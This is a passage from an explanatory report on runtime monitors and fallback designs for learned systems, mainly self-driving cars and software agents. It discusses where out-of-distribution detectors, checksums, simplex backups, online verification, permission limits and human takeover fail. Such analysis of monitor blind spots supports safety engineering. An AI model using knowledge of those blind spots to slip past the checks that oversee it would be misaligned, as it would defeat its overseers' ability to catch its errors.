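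Traditional monitors compare measurements with limits that experts set in advance, such as a maximum speed or temperature. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is much harder for computer vision, because there is often no simple alternative to the neural network. The paper's example is a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. If a simpler program could reliably do this with the same images, nobody would need the network. Monitors for learned components therefore mostly look for signs that tend to accompany errors.

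### What a monitor can watch

The operating conditions are the easiest thing to monitor. Designers specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as dry roads in daylight. A rain sensor and a clock can check some of these conditions without any access to the network.

But a network can also fail within its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs might flag such a sign. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score, and an image of that sign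 could look entirely familiar to the monitor. Dario and colleagues describe unfamiliarity as only a rough guide to errors, since models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

Watching the inputs can also reveal faults elsewhere in the system when those faults change the data that reach the model. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred camera images, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

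Other monitors read the network's own signals. The simplest triggers the fallback when the highest class probability drops below a threshold, but a network can be very confident about inputs far from its training data. The probabilities also hide whether the class scores behind them are large or small. A measure called the energy score keeps that information:

energy score = log(*e*^(*f*₁) + *e*^(*f*₂) + … + *e*^(*f*ₖ))

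Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the network's scores for its *k* classes, and the monitor accepts an input as familiar if its energy score is above a threshold. With two classes, scores of 10 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 99.995%, and so do scores of 2 and −8. Their energy scores are about 10 and 2, respectively, so a threshold of 5 would accept the first input and reject the second.

This should help with inputs that weaken the network's signals, as fog probably does. An input that strengthens them would get a high energy score and pass as familiar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) also describes a method that measures how far the internal signals are from the typical pattern of the nearest class. That could catch unusually strong signals as well as unusually weak ones. Both methods rely on signals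 from the network that may have gone wrong, so they can fail on the same inputs as the network.

A monitor can also check whether outputs are plausible and consistent over time. Dario and colleagues cite a monitor for object detectors that checks for objects of odd sizes or in odd places, labels that change from one image to the next, and objects that suddenly disappear.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a standard statistical method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), to software that predicts the movements of other vehicles. Soon after each prediction, the monitor can compare it with what the vehicle actually did. It keeps a running total *S* of the evidence that errors have grown:

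new *S* = the larger of 0 and old *S* + log(*g*(error) / *f*(error))

Here *f* shows how likely an error of that size is in familiar conditions, and *g* shows how likely it is in unfamiliar ones. If *g* is unknown, the method uses a copy of *f* shifted upwards by *κ*, the smallest increase in error that the designer wants to detect.

Suppose errors in familiar conditions follow a bell curve with an average of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and *κ* is also 1 metre. Each error then changes the total by its size in metres minus 1.5. Errors of 2.5, 3.0 and 2.7 metres take the total from 0 to 1.0, 2.5 and 3.7, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 raises the alarm at the third error. A single error of 3 metres adds only 1.5, and the total soon returns to zero if the next errors are normal. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

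### A monitor for speed signs

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tested an input monitor called SafeML in a small simulation of a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one at a set distance. A neural network read German speed-limit signs, and SafeML checked whether each image resembled the training images of the sign the network had named.

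SafeML compares the red, green and blue pixel values in an image separately with those in the training images. For each colour, it calculates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other. It then repeats the calculation with many random resamples of the data and finds the proportion whose distance is at least as large as the image's. If that proportion is 1% or less for any colour, SafeML flags the image as unreliable.

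A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities, takes in the flag along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It then calculates the probability of each of six states, ranging from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

A flag from SafeML was enough to make the critical state the most probable. In one case, the network misread a sign while the vehicle was travelling at 40 kilometres an hour with a safe gap in front. SafeML flagged the image, and the critical state had a probability of 54%, compared with 2% for "fully safe".

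Without SafeML, "fully safe" was the most probable state, at 42%, whether the network had read the sign correctly or had misread it and the vehicle was exceeding the real limit. When SafeML was running but raised no flag, the probabilities were the same. So if a misread sign looks statistically normal, the system will still report that all is safe. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors. They discuss two unflagged signs as misread, although their table lists both as read correctly.

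SafeML could miss a misread sign because it compares pixel values but not their positions. German signs for 30 and 80 kilometres an hour both have a red ring, a white centre and black digits, so their pixel values may be much the same.

The simulation doesn't show how often such misses happen. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images that the network had misread, and their main table lists only ten cases. In two of the eight cases that SafeML flagged, the network had read the sign correctly. They consider these false alarms acceptable because the fallback isn't disruptive, but whether they are acceptable also depends on how often they happen. If the test works as intended, about 1% of ordinary images will fail it by chance on any one colour. With three colours, between 1% and 3% of ordinary signs would trigger a false alarm.

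### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

A detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything a vehicle might encounter. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method can succeed this way. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, some method's error approaches the lowest possible for its type of detector. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, however common the unfamiliar inputs are.

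Detection is provably not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible, because the two can overlap. Suppose grainy night images make up 10% of the familiar inputs and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, and the images in the two groups look the same. If a proportion *α* of all inputs is unfamiliar, accepting the grainy images causes errors on 0.1 × *α* of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 0.1 × (1 − *α*). Accepting is better when *α* is below a half, and rejecting is better when it is above. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so a detector can't learn *α* from them.

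Detection can be impossible to learn even when the two kinds of data never overlap. The proof of this makes three assumptions:

- For every input, at least one of the available detectors would reject it.
- The detectors have limited flexibility, in a technical sense (a finite VC dimension) that generally holds for neural networks of a fixed size.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

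Digital images don't meet the last assumption, because there are only finitely many of them. Fang and colleagues show that detection is then learnable with a suitable network, as long as the data don't overlap. This result is of little practical help, because the number of possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, and the theorem does not guarantee that a realistic amount of training data would be enough.

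In theory, detection is more feasible when unfamiliar inputs are clearly different from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues find that it is learnable under suitable conditions if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of data, as with handwritten digits and photographs of animals. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a fixed gap is enough if the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case. They also prove that a lack of overlap without such a gap is not enough, even if the amount of data can vary, because infinitely many combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data are consistent with any finite training set. They suggest that practical detectors may perform well because real data and common benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap.

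These results concern what a method can guarantee across a range of situations, so they don't rule out a good detector for one vehicle and road. Given these results, though, it is risky to assume that a detector tested on obviously strange images will also catch subtler cases, such as the pedestrian in an unusual costume.

### Faults that give no sign

The numbers inside a network can also be corrupted when the input is ordinary. Many AI chips store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If a stray particle or an electrical disturbance flips one bit of the number 0.5, the result depends on which bit flips. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which a simple range check would catch. Flipping the last bit gives about 0.504, which will usually make no difference. The most troublesome changes alter the network's answer but are small enough to look normal.

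Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits in stored numbers, but it can't correct a wrong result from a faulty arithmetic circuit. Engineers call such wrong results silent data corruption because the chip reports no error. A fail-silent component, by contrast, stops producing output when it fails.

A checksum can reveal some of these errors. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying inputs by tables of weights. Suppose a table has the weights 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and 4 in its second, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The outputs are

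1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The monitor adds up the columns of weights in advance, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by the same inputs:

4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56

A separately calculated checksum should match the total of the outputs, 17 + 39 = 56. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 47, the outputs add up to 64, and the mismatch reveals the error. Chips round their results, so the check has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors. It also can't detect a wrong answer from the model when the chip has done the arithmetic correctly.

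Errors can also come from the software that delivers a model to its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made answers from the company's Claude models worse in August and September 2025 while the service kept running.

One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared the load between servers made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users sent to a wrong server tended to stay with it, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

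A configuration error on 25 August occasionally made the models favour text that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word, or part of a word, from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

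Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A fault that affects few answers is also hard to see in a test score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers. Its expected score falls to 79.4%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the drop of 0.6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

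Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, a plan to run tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. The character check should catch Thai text in an English answer but would miss a wrong word that fits the sentence. Continuous tests can help engineers repair a fault sooner, but they don't identify which individual answers are wrong, so they can't stop an agent from acting on one.

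### The cost of false alarms

Researchers often measure how well a detector separates two sets of data, which is different from measuring its coverage in use. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), for example, tests a detector for vehicle-prediction software on fairly realistic changes, including rain, sleet, snow and two cities that were not in the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The impossibility results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, also cover AUROC.

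AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't depend on where an operator sets the threshold or how rare malfunctions are, both of which matter a great deal in practice. Suppose one input in 10,000 causes a malfunction, and a monitor detects 95% of malfunctions and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs. In a million inputs there are 100 malfunctions, of which the monitor detects 95 and misses 5. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 inputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

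If a car analyses ten images a second and its monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. No operator could run a car that stopped so often, and each needless stop in traffic would create a risk. Raising the threshold so that the monitor reacts only to stronger evidence reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more malfunctions.

The table shows this trade-off for a million inputs, assuming that the monitor's scores for normal inputs and for malfunctions follow bell curves of equal width.

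| False-alarm rate | Malfunctions detected | Malfunctions missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |

Even at the highest threshold, the car's monitor would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes and miss eight times as many malfunctions as at the lowest. Yet its AUROC would be about 0.998, which is close to perfect.

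The right threshold depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Lowering the threshold from the highest in the table to the lowest catches 35 more malfunctions but adds 9,899 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed malfunction is at least 283 times as harmful as a false alarm, which could easily be true if the car slows slightly, but perhaps not if it stops in a motorway lane. Commercial pressure can also raise the threshold, because people notice when a car stops for no reason, whereas most missed malfunctions probably don't cause an accident.

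Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If errors are independent, requiring alarms on three images in a row lowers the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million, but it also lowers coverage from 95% to 86%. Consecutive images are nearly identical, though, so a strange poster that causes one false alarm will probably cause several, and the real improvement is smaller.

Some detection methods also need time to collect images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares tools that check each satellite or aerial image separately with tools that check for a change across a batch. Most of the single-image methods took a few milliseconds or less per image, but according to the paper they may be only modestly accurate. The batch methods can work well once they have enough images, but at ten images a second, a batch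 of 100 takes ten seconds to collect. That is fast enough to detect a lens getting dirty over several hours, but far too slow for the car approaching the pedestrian.

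## Can a simpler system take over?

A monitor can check whether a basic backup, such as a program that only brakes, could still bring the system to a safe state. This is easier than detecting when a neural network is wrong. If the backup takes control while a safe state is still reachable, a bad command from the network does no harm, even if nothing identifies the command as an error.

In the simplex architecture, a simpler system can take over from the main controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the design's three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller, usually a simple program that halts the system or holds it steady, is the backup. A monitor selects which of the two is in control. Engineers first used this design to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Learned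 controllers pose a similar problem, because nobody can be sure in advance how they will behave. In a related design, called doer and checker, the checker blocks any command from the doer that breaks a safety rule.

The backup can be simpler than the main controller because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to maintain or restore safety. For example, a robotaxi's backup has to be able to stop the car, but it doesn't need to find the passenger's address. According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the main difficulty is the switching logic, since the designer has to clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

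### When to hand over

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 10 metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, call the states from which failure is unavoidable the inevitable failure set. The monitor has to switch before the system enters that set, so the usual rule includes a margin:

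the main controller keeps control while *m*(*x*) ≥ *δ*, and otherwise the backup takes over

Here *m*(*x*) measures how far the state *x* is inside the region where the backup can still keep the system safe. The margin *δ* allows for delays and measurement errors. Sun and colleagues' monitor for humanoid robots uses the same rule but replaces *m* with a probability of stopping safely.

For a car, the rule can be quite simple. Suppose a car can see 60 metres ahead, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

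0.5*v* + *v*²/12

At 24 metres per second (86 kilometres an hour), the car covers 12 metres before it starts to brake and 48 metres while braking, a total of 60. This is the highest speed from which it can always stop within the visible distance. The checker needs only the speed, the visible distance, the reaction time and the braking rate, not the planner's reasons for choosing a higher speed.

The limit is safe only if those figures are right. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 84 metres to stop from 24 metres per second. After 60 metres it is still travelling at about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres an hour. The highest safe speed on the wet road is 20 metres per second. If thick fog suddenly cuts the view to 30 metres, a car doing 24 metres per second is going too fast to stop in time. It should have slowed to 16 metres per second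 before the fog got that thick. The formula also assumes that any obstacle is stationary. An oncoming car on a narrow road covers part of the same 60 metres, which leaves less room to stop.

A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant and can be dangerous, so some designs intervene gradually. Zheng and colleagues describe filters that choose the command closest to the planner's that doesn't use up the margin too quickly:

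next margin ≥ (1 − *γ*) × current margin

At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car in the example can stop in 43.3 metres, which leaves a margin of 16.7 metres. If *γ* is 0.2, the margin after the next control step must be at least 13.3 metres. The planner can still accelerate the car, but by less and less as the margin shrinks.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. Their version returns control to the neural network and retrains it on the situations that caused trouble. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a return once the system is safe and stable. If the conditions for switching in each direction are too close together, control can flip rapidly back and forth.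 Retraining may have a drawback, as Zheng and colleagues cite a concern that a controller may never learn robust behaviour if a filter keeps hiding its mistakes.

A large safety margin makes the backup take over when it isn't needed. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested its switching rule on a realistic model of a microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural controller. The backup took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and the system stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the controller's inputs. Switching this late requires an accurate model of the physical system, because an error in the model could make the switch come too late.

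The backup doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

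### Plans with a safe ending

Online verification applies this idea to a vehicle's movements over the next few seconds. The car may follow a new plan only if the plan ends in a manoeuvre that software has verified as safe. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle that the car repeats every time it plans:

1. The software predicts all the places that each detected road user could reach, given certain assumptions about their behaviour.
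2. It takes the first part of the planner's intended route and adds an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving onto the shoulder.
3. It calculates all the places the car itself could occupy along this combined route, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering, and looks for any overlap with the other road users.
4. If there is no overlap, the car drives the first part of the route. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that did.

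*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the logic as induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified emergency manoeuvre. In each cycle it either finds a new verified manoeuvre or uses the one it has, which is still safe because the verification allowed for everything other road users might do. So if the assumptions hold, the car always has a safe manoeuvre available.

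Pek and colleagues keep the latest emergency manoeuvre in a separate memory, so the car can carry it out even if the main computer or the safety software fails. The software planned the manoeuvre before the failure, so the car doesn't need new information about its surroundings. The car still needs working brakes, steering and a controller to follow the plan.

The planner can be any kind of system, since the software checks every plan before the car follows it. In *SanDRA* (2025), for example, a language model makes the driving decisions, and a similar check keeps an emergency manoeuvre available.

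The prediction covers only a few seconds because the possible positions spread out quickly. Pek and colleagues assume cars can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, so a car on a motorway could be 4 metres behind its constant-speed position after one second and 36 metres behind after three. If the software predicted much further ahead, other cars' possible positions would fill the road and no plan would pass.

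### Assumptions about other road users

Even when planning only a few seconds ahead, the software can't allow for everything that is physically possible. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, points out that a car that did so could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might swerve into its lane. He therefore aims for what he calls legal safety, meaning that the car avoids collisions as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. He considers absolute safety impossible, since another driver can always hit the car from behind.

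Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles don't reverse in their lane, don't enter a lane of oncoming traffic, don't exceed a maximum acceleration and stop accelerating at a set speed. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that rule for that road user and allows for more kinds of movement. This helps if the car still has room to react when it detects the violation.

In their tests, Pek and colleagues also assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. Under that assumption, a pedestrian starting from a standstill would cover at most 1.2 metres in two seconds, but a child running after a ball could easily cover more. In the Cruise accident, another car threw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, which no rule about normal walking would have predicted.

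Legal safety is therefore a weaker claim than failing safe. A car can be legally safe and still kill someone who runs into the road. Zheng and colleagues add that the emergency manoeuvre could cause a collision when other people don't behave as the model predicts. For instance, a driver following too closely may hit a car that brakes hard.

Koschi's software also assumes that road users may be hidden in any relevant area the sensors can't see, such as behind a parked lorry. It places imaginary "phantom" road users there and predicts their movements too. The car then has to approach slowly enough to stop if someone is there.

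Researchers have tested these methods on real vehicles. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. Koschi reports tests in traffic that included jaywalking pedestrians and taxis that braked suddenly.

The best-known results come from *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which applied the method to critical urban situations. The researchers built a simulation from data recorded on test drives in the city, according to *The accident preventers* (2020), an article by their university, the Technical University of Munich. The software looked three to six seconds ahead. The researchers found that it prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and didn't make the car drive worse. These results support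 the calculations, but a simulation based on drives in one city can't show how often people elsewhere break the assumptions.

### Permission that runs out

Online verification lets the planner drive for only a short time. If the software doesn't approve a new plan before that time runs out, the car stops. Some dangerous machinery works on the same principle, often called permit logic. It runs only while it keeps receiving permission, which is withdrawn if there is any doubt.

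The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is a good example because its beams can badly damage the machine. Sakharov calculates a beam's energy by multiplying the number of proton bunches by the number of protons per bunch and the energy per proton. The original design values of 2,808 bunches, 115 billion protons per bunch and 7 trillion electronvolts per proton give about 360 million joules, which is about the energy of a 400-tonne train travelling at 150 kilometres an hour.

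At the Large Hadron Collider, separate systems monitor things like the magnets, the vacuum and stray particles from the beam, and each sends a "safe to continue" signal. While all the required signals are present, another signal circulates around the 27-kilometre ring. If a system stops sending its signal, a cable breaks or the electronics lose power, the circulating signal stops. Magnets then steer the beam out of the ring and into a large block of graphite within about 0.3 milliseconds. These magnets need electricity, so capacitors store the energy in advance. There are 15 of these magnets, although 14 are enough.

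The principle is the same as in a railway track circuit. The drawback is that the machine also stops when nothing is wrong. If 20 systems each withdraw permission by mistake once in 1,000 hours, the machine will stop needlessly about every 50 hours. At the collider, these stops take time away from experiments. On a road, a whole fleet can lose permission at once if that permission depends on one remote server, as may have happened in Wuhan.

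Permit logic also doesn't help when a system wrongly gives permission. If a car may keep driving as long as its camera network reports a clear road, a network that has missed a pedestrian will keep renewing the permission.

### What the checker knows

The main objection to all these designs is that the checker often relies on the same learned perception as the component it checks. Pek and colleagues' software needs only the planned routes and the obstacles that the car has detected. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the software doesn't predict where she could move, and it can approve a plan that goes straight through her even though its calculations are correct.

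The checker can deal with small errors. If a pedestrian's position is uncertain by half a metre, the software can add half a metre around the area she might occupy. But extra space doesn't help if she isn't on the list. Phantom road users don't help either if she is in plain view, because the car places them only in areas it has identified as hidden from its sensors.

Zheng and colleagues find the same gap throughout the field. Researchers can often guarantee that a vehicle will stay within physical limits if its measurement errors stay within known bounds. They rely mostly on tests and statistics for misunderstood scenes and unfamiliar objects. Formal proofs about perception networks generally cover only limited changes to an image, such as slight noise in the pixels. Many backup designs also assume that the system detects a fault immediately. But a camera may drift out of alignment gradually,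 and the system may switch to the backup late or switch back and forth.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a similar problem with checks on operating conditions. A system that should drive only in good weather has to recognise bad weather, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will make mistakes too. Detectors of unfamiliar objects are also imperfect. A network learns only the features needed for its training task, so a detector may miss a new object that differs from familiar ones only in other features.

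Agents pose a more basic problem, because for many of their tasks nobody can write down what counts as safe. The harness of Dip and colleagues could check counts because correct counts have to add up. An email that gives a customer the wrong refund policy has no such inconsistency. Its grammar and address are correct, so a checker would need the policy to find the mistake. Developers can use another language model as the checker, but it is also a learned component and may make the same mistake.

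### Making the checker's job easier

Each reply to this objection is an attempt to make safety depend less on the learned component, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby also recommend.

One option is to give the checker its own sensors. Radar or a laser scanner can detect that something solid is ahead without identifying it, so a separate emergency brake that uses one could stop for a pedestrian whom the camera network missed. But if the brake responds to every reflection, it will stop for harmless objects, and if it ignores weak reflections, it may miss a person. It also can't tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road, so it may react only once the child is in front of the car.

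A backup can even work with almost no information about the outside world. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel speed and steering angle, and could stop a car that has lost all its cameras and satellite positioning. However, a heading error of one degree would put the car about a metre off course after 60 metres, which can be enough to leave the lane. The car also can't avoid anything that enters its path while it stops.

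Designers can also restrict where and how the system operates. At 5 metres per second, the car in the earlier example needs only 4.6 metres to stop, so a simple short-range sensor may be enough. For a robot in a fenced area, "stop if anyone comes in" is a complete safety rule, and a light beam across the entrance can enforce it. This is harder on public roads. Satellite positioning can confirm that a car is on a motorway, but the National Academies' example of a system limited to motorways in good weather still uses computer vision to check for fog and rain. New kinds of objects also turn up within the permitted conditions.

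The National Academies recommend that a system respond to uncertainty by acting cautiously and gathering more information. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down, which shortens its stopping distance, and check again from closer range. This works well when the network has low confidence in its classification, but not when it classifies a person as background with high confidence.

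The closest equivalent for software agents is to limit their permissions. Operating systems and online services can enforce these limits whatever the language model produces. An agent that sorts email could be allowed to read and label messages but not send or delete them. An agent that pays bills could have a limit of $100 per payment and $500 per day, which would have blocked the $5,000,000 transfers in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. Developers can also add permit logic by giving an agent a password that expires after ten minutes unless another program renews it.

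These limits are better at containing damage than at preventing mistakes. The agent that pays bills can still send $100 to the wrong person five times a day, and an email agent with permission to write to customers can send them invented figures. Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files, but it may need both permissions for its job. Developers can forbid less when an agent's job is broader. For example, an agent that repairs a company's servers needs enough access to break them.

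## Can a person take over?

When an agent needs broad permissions and no simple program can judge its commands, a designer can still put a person in charge of the dangerous steps. Similarly, an autopilot hands control to the pilots, a partly automated car hands it to the driver, and a robotaxi sends a question to a remote worker. People can deal with situations that nobody planned for, whereas a backup program can only carry out the few manoeuvres its designers prepared.

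For a person to take over successfully, something has to warn them that the system needs help. They then have to understand the situation and act before the hazard causes harm, and their controls have to work. Even trained pilots have failed when one of these conditions was missing.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012), the speed readings briefly disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls dropped from normal law to alternate law. As designed, the system stopped relying on bad data and left two co-pilots in control of an aircraft that could still fly.

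The flight recorders, as transcribed by the BEA, show what happened next:

| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilot at the controls takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 97 | The captain, who had left for his rest, returns to the cockpit |
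| About 100 | The stall warning stops as the speed readings become invalid again |
| 263 | The recording ends |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The co-pilot mostly kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell into the Atlantic at around 10,000 feet a minute, killing all 228 people on board.

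The pilots had more than four minutes, and their controls worked, but they did not understand what was happening. The BEA found that they never connected the lost airspeed with the procedure for it, although all three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The warnings probably added to the confusion. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

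An automatic system often hands over control because its information has become unreliable, and the person may have to work with the same information. Learned components have this problem too. If a car hands over control because heavy rain obscures its cameras' view, the driver has to look through the same rain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. In October 2018, a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 triggered it more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who named the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed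 in March 2019 after a similar fault, and the two accidents killed 346 people in total.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and counter it immediately. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing's simulator tests didn't expose the weakness in this assumption because they reproduced the movement MCAS would cause but not the sensor fault behind it. A real sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude, so the accident crews had to interpret several symptoms at once rather than the single one the test pilots faced.

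The pilots were also slower than Boeing had assumed. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, the safety assessment allowed three seconds for a response, but the accident crew and the crew of the previous flight, which had the same fault, each took about eight seconds to start correcting the movement. ThePrint reported that the earlier crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening and switch MCAS off.

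In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to a congressional report described by Fortune (2020). However, Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the failure and three to react, followed accepted certification standards (Aviation Week, *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*).

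On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots found the cause, discussed the right switches and apparently used them. The switches cut MCAS off from the motor that moves the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, but also cut off the pilots' own electric control of it. The controls they had left were not good enough, because the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and the forces on it made the backup hand wheel hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

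The earlier Lion Air crew used the same switches, flew on with the hand wheel and landed. Pilots could therefore be the fallback for this fault, but they succeeded on only one of these three flights.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 sets of results, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

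Part of this range comes from what the drivers were doing. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound than to a purely visual warning, though few studies compared the two. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time, but a real driver may go months without practice.

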